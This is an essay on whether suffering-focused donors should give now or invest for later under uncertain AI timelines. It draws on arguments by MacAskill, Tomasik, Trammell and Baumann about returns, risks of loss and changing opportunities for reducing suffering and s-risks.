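# Whether suffering-focused donors should give now or save for later, under uncertain AI timelines

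## The choice a suffering-focused donor faces

A donor can give money away now, or invest it and give a larger sum later. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for 200 years after his death, and in 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million (Founders Pledge, *Investing to give report*, 2020). Investing in order to give much later is now called patient philanthropy. Much of the writing on it comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to do the most good.

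Advanced AI makes the choice harder. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Either could arrive before a donor has given their savings away, and forecasts of when differ widely. The donor's investments might then soar in value. The donor might also find much better uses for the money than those available today, or might no longer be able to achieve anything important with it.

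Suffering-focused donors prioritise reducing suffering, wholly or to a large degree, over creating happiness or preserving life. In a general introduction to such views, Knutsson and Vinding describe them as varied, with no sharp boundary around what counts. Strong negative utilitarians hold that only minimising suffering matters. Others also give weight to happiness, rights or virtues, and most suffering-focused views are pluralistic in this way, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). The main concern is usually severe suffering, such as torture or starvation, rather than everyday discomfort. Knutsson and Vinding argue that relieving such suffering is urgent in a way that making a contented person happier is not. This argument doesn't settle when to give, because someone in agony in 2036 will need help as urgently as someone in agony today.

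Some of these donors worry most about suffering that does not exist yet. An s-risk (suffering risk) is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) gives examples: an AI might run huge numbers of simulated people who can suffer, a malevolent dictator might take power permanently, or settlers might carry wild animals, and their suffering, to other planets. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni) sorts the risks by cause into incidental (a side effect of some large project), agential (deliberate harm) and natural (no agent intervenes). Baumann accepts that any one scenario may be very unlikely. The case for concern rests on the number of unrelated routes to such an outcome, and on the precedent of factory farming, where people adopted the cheapest way to produce meat and caused immense suffering. Because an empty universe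 contains no suffering, preventing s-risks is a different goal from preventing human extinction.

Suppose a suffering-focused donor has $100,000 in a donor-advised fund, where money she has already committed to charity can stay invested until she recommends grants. She has three options. She can relieve suffering that exists today, for instance by funding bednets against malaria or campaigns against cages for hens. She can fund work now on s-risks, a field so small that Baumann names only two organisations explicitly focused on it, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. Or she can leave the money invested and give later.

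### Which suffering, and when

Saving is a decision about when to give, although the list makes it look like a third cause. The donor must also decide which suffering to address, and neither decision settles the other. She might save for s-risk research that nobody yet knows how to do, or to relieve the kind of suffering that exists now. For example, a donor who cares about malaria could hold money back in case gene drives, a technology that might wipe out the disease cheaply, prove safe.

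In 2020, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, compared giving today with investing for ten years before giving. It made a rough estimate that waiting would achieve, on average, nine times as much for donors who wanted the greatest long-term impact, 4.2 times as much for those who wanted to avert animal suffering in the near term, and 2.1 times as much for those who wanted to help the current generation of people.

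However, the averages overstate the case for saving. For the long-term aim, the 90 percent interval ran from 0.1 to almost 40, so a minority of very good outcomes pulled the mean up. The chance that waiting would beat giving now by any margin was 70 percent for that aim, 60 percent for animals and 50 percent for the current generation. The researchers relied on historical data and expert surveys, and advised readers to treat the precise results with caution. None of the three aims is specifically s-risk reduction.

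The choice of cause affects when to give but does not settle it, mostly because donors can expect to learn more about some causes than others by waiting. Charity evaluators have studied global health for years, while research on how to influence the long-term future is young, so a donor who waits can expect to learn more about influencing the long-term future. S-risk work is younger still, and Baumann grants that future generations will probably know better which s-risks are most serious. But he gives several reasons not to leave the work to them. Society may by then have locked itself into a bad course. Later researchers will be better placed partly because they can build on earlier research, which someone has to pay for. Future generations may also not care enough to act unless a movement of people who do has had time to grow.

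### MacAskill's 2019 framework

The philosopher William MacAskill set out the considerations in *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019). He treats some of them as minor because a donor-advised fund deals with them. One is tax relief, which the donor gets when she pays into the fund. Another is what he calls weakness of will, the risk that people who plan to give later will spend the money on themselves instead. The imaginary donor cannot spend the fund's money on herself because it pays out only to registered charities, but she can still change her mind about which charities deserve the money.

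Changing opportunities matter more. As the world gets richer, people solve their own most pressing problems, and other donors fund the cheapest remaining ways to help. An extra dollar achieves less when other donors fund the same work, an effect known as crowding. MacAskill guesses that good opportunities are, on the whole, becoming scarcer. This seems less true for a donor concerned with animals because, by his figures, the number of animals Americans raised for food grew from 1.8 billion in 1960 to 9.2 billion in 2015.

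Even when opportunities are getting worse, waiting can do more good than giving now, through a strategy he calls "watch then pounce". Suppose the best current opportunity is worth 1 per dollar. Each year there is a 10 percent chance that a new one worth 2 appears; otherwise the best available loses 20 percent of its value. Over seven years, the chance that the new opportunity appears is 52 percent, and 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly better than giving at once. If it doesn't appear, the donor can still fund the old opportunity, by then worth 0.21, which raises the expected value to about 1.14. The example leaves out investment returns and the risk of losing the money.

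Learning usually favours waiting, because the donor can benefit from other people's research at almost no cost. It favours giving now when her own money would pay for the learning, for example by funding a research project or a new organisation that could not otherwise start. The prospect that her values will change can favour either choice. MacAskill would defer to his future self if the change came from careful reflection and argument, and would resist it if it came from bias or self-interest. This matters a good deal to a suffering-focused donor because, if she comes to care chiefly about a large and happy future, her fund may go to preventing extinction, which her present self might value far less.

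Saving also lets donors earn investment returns, and MacAskill rejects the argument that giving earns a higher one. Studies of cash transfers to poor households, for example, found returns of 30 to 39 percent a year, well above the stock market. But he argues that the recipients will not reinvest all their gains in whatever does the most good, so the benefits spread out until they grow only as fast as the world economy, at about 2.25 percent a year. He makes an exception for charities that raise more money for the donor's own cause than they spend. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded and which asks people to pledge part of their income, gave a lowest estimate of $6 raised for every $1 it spent. Recruiting people to work on s-risks might have a similar compounding effect, though nobody has a comparable figure for it.

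MacAskill groups the major considerations into six rows: special relationships, opportunities, knowledge, values, movement growth and the amount of money available. The donor scores each from 1 (give now) to 7 (give later), and a total of 24 means indifference. He warns against trusting the total, since splitting a row in two would double its weight. His more useful conclusion is that investment returns, which get the most attention, may matter least. Thirty years of investment multiplies a gift by 4.3 at 5 percent a year and by about 7.5 at 7 percent, while the cost of saving a life ranged from about $3,500 through bednets to about $7 million through US government spending, a factor of 2,000.

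A reader of Harris's summary objected that the paper predates both ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose failure removed a major source of effective altruist funding. The objection about AI applies directly to MacAskill's ranking, because the ranking is based on ordinary stock-market returns.

### The break-even condition

A short formula shows where the disagreements lie. Let a dollar given now do one unit of good. Invested at a yearly return r, after inflation, it becomes (1 + r)^T dollars in T years. Let p be the chance that the money can still be used for its purpose by then, and let k be how much a later dollar achieves relative to a dollar now. Saving wins if

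(1 + r)^T × p × k > 1.

This is the Founders Pledge model in symbols. The donor has to compare saving with the best thing she could fund today, in any cause. If she thinks s-risk work now does five times as much good per dollar as present relief, then a dollar saved for present relief must eventually do more than five times as much good as a dollar spent on it now.

A common assumption for r is 5 percent. Hoeijmakers (2020), in *The case for investing to give later*, bases it on the returns of global shares since 1900. American shares returned more, an inflation-adjusted 6.6 percent a year from 1900 to 2025 according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*. But the United States was one of the century's best-performing markets, and nobody in 1900 could be sure of picking it. American bonds returned only 1.6 percent a year after inflation.

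The chance p depends on the philanthropic discount rate, the yearly rate at which a donor should discount later giving because the money may be lost, seized, misdirected or useless by then. This rate sometimes includes changes in what a dollar can achieve, but here those are counted only in k. Hoeijmakers puts the yearly risk of outright loss between 0.1 percent, a low estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, and 4 percent, the rate at which American nonprofits close. He expects the true figure to be nearer the bottom. Saved money is also subject to value drift, a change in a donor's or foundation's aims that redirects the money to other ends. Surveys suggested a rate of about 10 percent a year for individual effective altruists, and he guesses 2 percent for a committed donor who sets up the right legal safeguards.

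A combined risk of 5 percent a year is on the cautious side of those figures for a committed donor. At that rate, p over ten years is 0.95^10, or 0.60. Returns of 5 percent a year would turn $100,000 into about $163,000, a factor of 1.63. The product is 0.98, so waiting leaves the donor, on average, with slightly less usable money than she started with. Saving reduces more suffering only if later opportunities are more than about 3 percent better than today's.

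Small changes in these rates can change whether giving now or saving is better. The product rises to 1.32 with the lowest loss rate and 2 percent drift, and falls to 0.57 with 10 percent drift and no other losses.

AI could change the inputs by much more than that. In Forethought's podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), MacAskill and Tom Davidson say that returns of 10 to 100 times are plausible for philanthropists who take transformative AI seriously. They think markets have not priced this in. In the other direction, Dickens plans the spending of his donor-advised fund in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026) on the assumption that his money will stop mattering after the singularity, his term for when AI transforms everything. A donor who shares that assumption and thinks the singularity is 90 percent likely within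 ten years should set p at 0.1.

| Assumptions over ten years | Growth | p | Growth × p | Saving wins if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% return, 5% yearly risk | 1.63 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Tenfold return, 5% yearly risk | 10 | 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| 5% return, p = 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 6.1 |
| Tenfold return, p = 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With a tenfold return, the donor should save even if later dollars do only a fifth as much good as dollars today. If p is 0.1 and returns are ordinary, saving is better only if later dollars do more than six times as much good as dollars today. If p is 0.1 and the return is tenfold, the two effects cancel out.

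A tenfold return in ten years requires about 26 percent a year, and people disagree about whether to expect that. One commenter on Dickens's post suggested 50 to 100 percent a year for funds that bet on AI, citing their recent record. Dickens, who assumes 5 percent, replied that shares that have done very well for three to five years tend to lag afterwards, and that other investors can see the same record.

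The last row of the table matters because r and p are probably linked. The events that would make AI shares rise sharply are also the ones most likely to leave money useless. Suppose the donor thinks the first and last rows equally likely. If she multiplies growth by chance within each row, then averages the results, she gets 0.99, which doesn't favor saving. If she instead averages the growth factors (5.8) and the chances (0.35) separately before multiplying, she gets 2.0 and saves everything. That figure is too high because the large return comes mostly in the world where she can't use it.

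The formula also fixes T in advance, so it understates the value of keeping options open. Founders Pledge points out that giving is irreversible, whereas a donor who invests can still give next year if an excellent opportunity appears.

Each case below involves a disagreement about r, p or k. The economist Philip Trammell bases his argument for patience on r. He argues that most people prefer to have things now, so those willing to wait can earn a good return. These disagreements lead to very different budgets. MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. In August 2026, Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replied that the figure should be 30 to 50 percent. It accepts that AI investments could have very high returns, but predicts that philanthropic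 funding will grow even faster, which would lower k.

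## Dividing the budget: Brian Tomasik's 40 percent for present suffering

So far the donor has compared saving with the single best thing she could fund today. In *Should altruists focus on reducing short-term or far-future suffering?*, Brian Tomasik (2015) argues for funding two things. Tomasik is a former Microsoft engineer whose essays did much to start the study of wild-animal suffering. He compares the Humane Slaughter Association (HSA), a British nonprofit that supports research and training for less painful transport and slaughter of farmed animals, with the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which studied how to reduce suffering in the long run. He discloses that he helped create FRI and only supports HSA. FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020 (EA Forum, *Brian Tomasik*).

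By "far-future work", Tomasik means making the future more humane without changing the chance that humanity survives. He excludes preventing human extinction because he fears it could increase suffering by making space colonisation more likely. He treats AI differently from other extinction risks because a rogue AI would probably colonise space anyway, and he thinks it reasonably likely that work against AI risk reduces suffering on balance.

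### The calculation

Tomasik starts from a common argument that far-future work must win. The future might contain 10^38 beings living for 10^10 years, which makes 10^48 years of life. Every charity has some effect on that future, if only by accident. Let m be the tiny fraction of it that the short-term charity improves. Suppose the far-future charity is just 1 percent better at this and, to be conservative, helps nobody in the near term. The short-term charity also helps at most billions of animals directly, say 10^9. Then the two charities achieve:

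Short-term: 10^9 + m × 10^48

Far-future: 0 + 1.01 × m × 10^48

The far-future charity wins if its extra 1 percent is worth more than the billion animals:

0.01 × m × 10^48 > 10^9, so m > 10^9 / 10^46 = 10^-37.

This treats helping one animal as equal to improving one year of a future life. That is crude, but giving each animal a thousand times as much weight raises the threshold only to 10^-34.

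There are many reasons to think m is small. There may be no far future, or few beings in it who can feel. Chance or evolutionary pressure may cancel any influence people have on it now, and later generations may prevent most of the preventable suffering without our help. It is also hard to know which way to influence it. People who accept the argument reply that all these doubts together do not bring m below 10^-37. Tomasik adds that a donor's guesses need only be slightly better than a coin toss. If her intuition is right 50.0000000001 percent of the time, she has an edge of two in a trillion, which is still far more than 10^-37.

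The far-future charity may still be only slightly better, however. If m is 10^-30, ten million times the threshold, the billion animals are negligible and the far-future charity does 1.01 times as much good as the short-term one. A donor who picked the short-term charity would lose about 1 percent of her impact. The huge future multiplies the side effects of both charities, so it can determine which is better while leaving them nearly equal. The actual difference depends on how much better FRI is at steering the future, and the 1 percent is only an illustration.

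### Why far-future work doesn't win by thousands of times

FRI could be a thousand times better than HSA only if HSA's effect on the long run were less than a thousandth of FRI's, which Tomasik doubts. Most people don't see humane slaughter as radical, so reforms of it help make animal welfare mainstream, a first step towards moral concern for everything that can suffer. He does expect a charity that aims at the far future to affect it more than one that does so by accident, but there are many more short-term charities, and one of them may happen to have excellent side effects. He concludes that far-future charities are not millions or billions of times better than short-term ones, and probably not thousands.

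That reasoning assumes the side effects are good. Tomasik felt comfortable supporting only two animal charities, HSA and Animal Ethics, which raises concern for animals in the wild. He worried that other animal charities encourage people to preserve wilderness, which would also preserve the suffering of the animals that live there. In *Why I support the Humane Slaughter Association* (2015), he writes that HSA seems less likely than most to do this, though it could lead consumers to assume that meat is humane. Far-future work is riskier still, and he puts the chance of accidentally making the far future worse at "uncomfortably close to 50%". Research can also help people with opposite aims. Most people want to spread life, so an insight that makes everyone more effective may increase suffering overall.

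Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises another doubt, about the method. He distrusts following one chain of expected-value reasoning wherever it leads, and prefers to weigh many rough considerations, with none allowed to outweigh all the others. His approach might still favour the far future, but not simply because of its size. Tomasik has some sympathy with this view, because new considerations have repeatedly overturned his own conclusions. His main answer is to avoid acting rashly on any one speculative argument and to build up the ability to study such questions. That favours funding research early and making large commitments later.

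Tomasik thinks the best objection within expected-value reasoning comes from anthropics, the study of what people can infer from their own position as observers. If 10^38 beings will ever live, it would be an extraordinary coincidence to be among the few who can steer all their lives. Perhaps we are in a simulation, and the vast future will never happen. If the probability of having such influence shrinks in proportion to the size of the future, that size cancels out of the expected-value calculation. Tomasik replies that even a small chance that this penalty does not apply is enough to restore the original argument, but he admits that his reply is the kind of wager the penalty was meant to stop.

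Finally, other people may eventually take up neglected topics. In 2012 Tomasik thought that hardly anyone was considering the suffering of digital beings, but he later found many papers on artificial suffering. He still thought AI was among the most important areas for altruists to work on, but he considered it much less urgent after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* greatly increased interest in it. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, possibly more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, had received in the previous decade. Tomasik thought that wild-animal suffering, insect suffering and negative utilitarianism still needed altruists' help.

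Of Tomasik's considerations, this one has weakened the most since he wrote. He assumed that the most serious problems with AI were many decades away, which left others plenty of time to notice them. A donor who expects AGI within ten years can't count on others noticing in time. The interest that has arrived since then went mostly to AI safety in general, while s-risk work remained tiny.

*Should altruists prioritize the far future*, a supplement to Tomasik's essay, puts the far future's share of expected suffering at 92 percent, and its share of what matters for choosing between actions at 90 percent. That makes far-future effects about nine times as important as near-term ones. The ratio isn't higher partly because the suffering of insects and small marine animals may dominate the near term, and reducing it may be about as hard and as neglected as far-future work. The percentages are one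 person's judgement, but they fit Tomasik's suspicion, in another essay, that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by at most 10 to 100 times, though some do net harm.

### Two utility functions

Tomasik thinks far-future work probably does more good in expectation, but he does not devote everything to it. He writes that he is haunted by the knowledge that others are enduring suffering as bad as torture, and that he has to do something about it. He feels the need to put at least about 40 percent of his resources into short-term relief. He arrived at this figure by introspection rather than from the expected-value calculation.

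The usual objection is that splitting donations is irrational. A small donor does not come close to using up what the best charity can usefully spend, so if her first dollar does more good at FRI than at HSA, her last dollar does too. What the split costs depends on the ratio between the charities. If FRI is 1.01 times as good per dollar, sending 40 percent to HSA loses 0.4 percent of the good she could have done. At nine times as good, it loses 36 percent. Even at a thousand times it loses just under 40 percent, since 60 percent of the money still goes to the better charity. (If HSA does net harm, the loss is larger.)

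Tomasik used to make this objection himself. He now answers that he has two utility functions, or separate rankings of outcomes. He wants to maximise expected value, which means accepting speculation about the far future, but he also needs to prevent torture-level suffering in the short run.

Having two utility functions is not enough to justify two grants. If the donor weights the functions and adds them up, she has a single function, and maximizing it will usually mean giving to one charity. That charity may not be the best by either original function. Suppose HSA scores 10 on present relief and 0 on the far future, FRI scores the reverse, and a third charity scores 8 on both. Splitting the money evenly between HSA and FRI yields 5 on each measure, while giving it all to the third charity yields 8 on each. Tomasik mentions a real candidate, Animal Ethics, whose work falls somewhere between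 the two kinds. He sees it as a drawback that, like FRI, it deals mainly in ideas and has not won concrete policy changes.

Splitting does make sense if each concern presses less as the donor spends more on it. Suppose she gives x thousand dollars to present relief and the rest of her $100,000 to the far future, and wants to maximise

0.4 × ln(x) + 0.6 × ln(100 − x).

The best x satisfies 0.4/x = 0.6/(100 − x), which gives x = 40. Tomasik does not offer this formula, but it reproduces his split. The answer stays at 40 however effective the charities are, because making one of them twice as effective only adds a constant to the total. This gives Tomasik what he wants, since even an astronomical estimate of one charity's impact cannot shift the whole budget to it. The drawback is that the split also would not change if the donor learned that the best present relief did a tenth as much good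 as she had thought.

Tomasik also argues that unease about a strange gamble can be a sign that something is wrong with it, and that competition from short-term work may keep far-future projects from becoming intellectual entertainment. He adds that an altruist who sets compassion aside to calculate better may gradually come to care less about suffering. These are good reasons to give something to present relief, but they don't support a figure as high as 40 percent. If the purpose is to stay compassionate, $5,000 might be enough. Justifying 40 percent requires the stronger claim that relieving agony in the short run matters to the donor for its own sake. Tomasik makes that claim openly, and says it is often better to admit a second value than to talk oneself into believing that far-future work is useless.

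### Whether the 40 percent has to go out now

The two-functions reply supports reserving a share of the money for beings whose suffering is real and clearly preventable, but it gives much less guidance on when to spend it. At a 5 percent return, $40,000 grows to about $65,000 in ten years, and animals will presumably still be dying painfully in slaughterhouses then. If waiting would relieve more of that suffering, a donor could set the money aside for it and still honour her second utility function.

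She could answer that she owes her help to those suffering today, but that doesn't fit Tomasik's own favourite charity well. He credits HSA with helping millions of animals over the coming decades, and most of the animals that benefit from better stunning methods are born after the donor pays for the research. It is hard to see why helping animals slaughtered in 2030 would satisfy the impulse to relieve present suffering if helping those slaughtered in 2040 would not.

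A better argument for spending now comes from Tomasik's reply to Carl Shulman, another writer on altruism. Shulman pointed out that if extra beings matter less and less as their number grows, present beings should also count for little, because so many humans and animals lived before them. Tomasik answered that his impulse is closer to an aversion to risk and ambiguity. A grant to HSA today has fairly predictable results, while money held until 2036 may be lost, diverted or useless, and uncertainty about AI makes those odds harder to judge. A donor who dislikes that kind of gamble should accept somewhat less expected relief to get it early. How much less depends on how strongly she dislikes it, and Tomasik gives no figure.

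Tomasik's giving record suggests that he never thought he had to donate the money at once. From 2009 to 2013 he gave $12,000 a year, the most that Microsoft would match dollar for dollar. In *My donations past and present*, he says the matching was the main reason he gave each year "rather than holding on to the money for better future opportunities". Matching doubled his gifts immediately, whereas money invested at a 5 percent return takes about 14 years to double. He sees a possible deadline for the far-future share because, as he explains in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, AGI might lock in values, after which activism could no longer change them.

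It is also unclear whether Tomasik still holds to 40 percent, since he warns readers that his views change regularly and that he cannot keep every page up to date. In a June 2022 note, he recommended the Center for Reducing Suffering first for the long-run future, with the Center on Long-Term Risk close behind. He advises both and thought the Center for Reducing Suffering needed money more. Yet he planned to give his personal wealth "over time" to charities that work mainly or only on animal welfare, partly to avoid feeling that he might be wasting his life on speculation. HSA was still his favourite. By July 2022, it had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, according to the EA Forum's entry *Humane Slaughter Association*, so a small donor's extra dollar may achieve less there than it did in 2015. Tomasik's home page still lists HSA, Animal Ethics and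 the two s-risk organisations as doing important work.

Under the 2015 split, the imaginary donor would set aside at least $40,000 for HSA or something similar and up to $60,000 for the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk. She could pay out the $40,000 over several years without breaking the compromise, although she would give it sooner if she were averse to gambles. The split does not specify whether she should give the $60,000 now or wait.

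## Saving for later: patient philanthropy and Baumann's version for suffering reducers

Tomasik's split leaves $60,000 for the far future but doesn't specify when to spend it. The best-known argument for keeping such money invested comes from Philip Trammell, who thinks markets pay people more for waiting than a patient donor needs. Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, asked whether this argument works for people who mainly want to reduce suffering. He had doubts about the returns but thought patience suited suffering reducers better than other donors with long-term aims, unless AI was about to transform the world.

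### Why markets might overpay a patient donor

Trammell's argument depends on pure time preference, the tendency to value one's own wellbeing less merely because it lies in the future. He explained it with round numbers in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*. Suppose anyone with a dollar can turn it into $1.06 by next year. If people are content with how much they save, they must value the two sums equally. They need some of the extra six cents because everyone will be richer next year, so it will cost perhaps 4 percent more to make someone better off by the same amount. The other 2 percent compensates them for their impatience. A donor who cares as much about pain next year as about pain today doesn't need that compensation, but she still receives it. After a year she has 6 percent more money and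 doing good costs 4 percent more, so she can do about 2 percent more good.

Let r be the return, c the yearly rise in the cost of doing a given amount of good, and i the impatience of ordinary investors. In Trammell's account, the market settles where

r = c + i.

Let δ be the philanthropic discount rate. A donor with no impatience of her own gains by waiting if

r − c > δ, and therefore if i > δ.

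A patient donor does more good by waiting only if other people's impatience exceeds the yearly risk to her fund. In Trammell's example, before any losses, waiting ten years multiplies the good she can do by 1.21, and waiting a hundred years multiplies it by 6.7. A yearly risk of 1 percent reduces the ten-year figure to 1.09, and a risk of 2 percent, Hoeijmakers's guess for value drift alone, eliminates the gain.

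Land prices give some idea of how little people pay for the distant future. Trammell said that a hundred-year lease costs about 90 percent as much as the land itself, so someone who buys land and leases it out for a century pays only about 10 percent of the price for everything after that. This implies a discount of roughly 2.3 percent a year beyond any growth in rents. Some of that discount may reflect fear of war or confiscation rather than impatience.

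A reader of Trammell's *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018) asked why financial advisers question clients about their tolerance for risk but never about their impatience, or "rate of pure time preference" (RPTP). Trammell granted that if the argument fails, the most likely reason is that people aren't really impatient in this sense. Some economists think people discount future payoffs only because those payoffs are uncertain. Trammell still thought the evidence favoured real impatience, partly because it explains differences in retirement saving better than risk tolerance does.

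The cost of helping some groups may also rise faster than the market return. Trammell accepts that this could be true of the world's poorest while their countries catch up with richer ones, but he argues that it can't last, because the donor can always instead give money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves. He calculates that doing so after about 279 years would create more welfare than giving to the poorest today. By then, the fund would be 165,000 times larger at 4.4 percent a year, while the investors would be only about 250 times richer at 2 percent growth.

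A suffering-focused donor can't use this fallback, because making a rich investor slightly happier does nothing about torture or starvation. Trammell says the calculation fails for anyone who gives extra moral weight to the badly off. She has to consider how the cost of relieving the suffering she cares about will change. Baumann suggests that the cost of cash transfers rises with economic growth, while the cost of helping wild animals rises only with general prices. If so, c is about zero after inflation for wild animals, and saving looks much better than in Trammell's example.

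After readers objected, Trammell clarified that his 2018 argument doesn't cover research. He thought then that the prospect of learning how to do good should outweigh every other consideration about timing, and agreed that funding research into priorities might be better than waiting. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) extended the analysis to efforts to improve the long-term future and concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

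### When other funders are in a hurry

The donor also has to consider what other funders will do with their money. Suppose a less patient foundation already pays for s-risk research. If she gives $10,000 this year, the foundation may cut its own grant, and her gift then buys little extra research now. If she keeps the money, she can pay for research after the foundation has spent its budget. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found that in the simplest versions of his model, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient ones spend nothing later. The impatient funders benefit from moving first, because they can spend quickly and leave the patient ones to pay for everything afterwards.

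In his 2020 paper, the patient donor can also influence her partners. She often does best to invest everything until she is rich enough to subsidise their later spending, on the schedule she prefers. The gain from acting patiently, relative to what she could achieve otherwise, grows without limit as her share of the funding shrinks. That seems to favour small donors. But MacAskill's 2026 case for saving rests on AI rather than impatience, and according to Forethought, he thinks waiting makes much less sense for small donors.

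Such a plan takes a long time. Trammell guessed that if a narrow cause had two equally rich funders, one perfectly patient and one about as impatient as most people, the patient one should start spending after about fifty years. A donor who expects AGI within twenty years can't count on completing that plan.

Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is coming soon has an important and brief opportunity to spend. By "soon" he mostly meant within the next decade. If it arrives later, he found it unclear whether to spend or save, because AI could also raise returns, create better uses for money and make property rights more secure.

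In 2021 Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests gifts until an exceptional opportunity appears, perhaps centuries from now. It began with $1 million. According to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it will become independent when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* gives the current balance as about $3.25 million. With 5 percent annual growth and no new gifts, the fund would hold about $4.1 million in 2031, so it needs new gifts to reach even the lower target. Its managers, who include Trammell and Hoeijmakers, make one small grant a year to stay in practice. The 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

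Giving What We Can no longer recommends the fund because, as it explains in *Founders Pledge*, it now relies only on charity evaluators that it has investigated and chosen. For the imaginary donor, the more basic problem is that the fund aims mainly to reduce existential risk, not s-risks. Her donor-advised fund already lets her wait while keeping control over which cause her money supports.

### Low interest rates and the price of risk

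If most people are impatient, even safe loans should earn a good interest rate. In August 2020, safe rates were very low, arguably below inflation. Baumann took this as evidence against the claim that most people are impatient. He suspected that many rich people don't know what to do with their money, so they save it and push rates down. He also noted that central banks strongly influence rates.

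A longer horizon doesn't obviously improve a donor's return. The return over 200 years is the compounded return of ten 20-year periods, so if ordinary savers are patient enough to drive down the 20-year return, a donor who thinks in centuries earns that same low return in each period.

Dickens disagreed in the comments, writing that safe rates might rise and that if impatient people dominate the market, rates will always be high enough to reward patient ones. But he didn't know how to reconcile that with real rates that were negative or close to zero. Baumann replied that even 30-year rates were only 1 to 2 percent, and that an Austrian 100-year bond paid 0.88 percent. Dickens answered that thirty years is a very short time for a philanthropist who might wait hundreds or thousands of years.

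Dickens was right that rates could rise, and they rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. In his second point, he mostly restates the theory that the low rates had called into question. A donor who is worried about AGI cares about the next ten to thirty years, so the yield on a 30-year bond is more useful to her than a theory about the next thousand years.

To earn more than the safe rate, a donor has to buy risky assets such as shares. Baumann expected global shares to return about 5 percent a year before inflation, well below the historical figures, which he thought were too high because they come from markets that survived. Investors earn the extra return on shares for bearing risk. An altruist might earn it because she tolerates risk better than most people, even if she is no more patient.

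If she is at all averse to risk, the expected return overstates what the investment is worth to her. Baumann recommends using the certainty equivalent instead, meaning the guaranteed return that she would find exactly as good as the risky one. A common approximation is

certainty equivalent = expected return − ½ × A × σ²,

where σ is the volatility (the standard deviation of yearly returns) and A is her risk aversion. At A = 0 she cares only about the average. At A = 1 she would accept an even chance of doubling or halving the fund, but nothing worse. At A = 3 she would refuse that bet.

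Suppose a donor's investments have an expected return of 6 percent and a volatility of 16 percent. The variance is 0.16² = 0.0256, and each unit of risk aversion lowers her risk-adjusted return by half the variance, or 1.28 percentage points a year.

| Risk aversion | Certainty equivalent | What $100,000 is worth to her after ten years | Yearly gain if doing good costs 4% more each year |
|---|---|---|---|
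| 0 | 6.0% | $179,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 4.7% | $159,000 | 0.7 points |
| 3 | 2.2% | $124,000 | −1.8 points |

At a risk aversion of 3, Trammell's 2 percent advantage becomes a loss, even before allowing for value drift or confiscation. Baumann's own examples are more favourable. For an investor with a risk aversion of 0.5 who borrows to double her stake in the market, he gave an expected return of 10.5 percent and a certainty equivalent of 6.1 percent. For an investor with a risk aversion of 1 who doesn't borrow, the figures were 5.1 and 3 percent.

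The donor's $100,000 is unlikely to use up the good opportunities in a whole cause, so an extra dollar does about as much good whether her own fund has done well or badly. That alone suggests her risk aversion should be near zero. However, other donors to the same cause probably own many of the same shares. In a crash they would all have less to give, and each remaining dollar would matter more, so she has reason to worry about losses that hit everyone at once.

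Baumann worried about a world war for the same reason. Share prices would collapse, and governments might take what was left, as they did in both world wars through taxes, inflation and forced loans. If a war also offered unusually good chances to prevent suffering, a donor who had invested in shares would have the least money when she could use it best. In a long peace her shares would do well, but charities might already have enough money. Very fast growth caused by AI might bring high returns and important opportunities at the same time, and Baumann couldn't say which of these possibilities should count most.

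### Why patience might suit suffering reducers

Baumann's case for patience relies more on k, the value of a later dollar relative to one today, than on investment returns. People can usually do more about a danger in the years or decades just before it arrives than long in advance. Serious s-risks require very advanced technology, and he thought they were probably far away. Most extinction risks would come sooner, so donors who worry about extinction had more reason to spend now. A suffering reducer could wait until it was clearer how s-risks would come about and what would prevent them.

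He also saw few urgent projects that would reduce s-risks directly. Research on suffering-focused priorities had arguably not found any intervention that was clearly very effective. Candidates included keeping malevolent people out of power, extending moral concern to more kinds of beings and improving political systems, but he thought their effects on s-risks were still too uncertain. He therefore favoured investing money alongside other ways of building up resources, such as researching priorities and growing the movement.

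Baumann's strongest reason for spending now was that s-risk work got very little money and might never be so neglected again. This is in tension with his advice to invest in both money and the movement, because the more people the movement recruits, the more they will give and the less a donor's savings will add.

### Plant's paradox

A donor who can always do more good by waiting will never give anything away. In *The Philanthropist's Paradox*, Plant (2017) imagines someone who sets up a trust and tells its managers to keep investing until the money will do as much good as possible. Every year they find that the money will do more good later, so it never helps anyone. Plant suggests that they could stop when they have enough to solve all the world's problems, or shortly before the universe ends, but he doesn't find these answers very satisfying.

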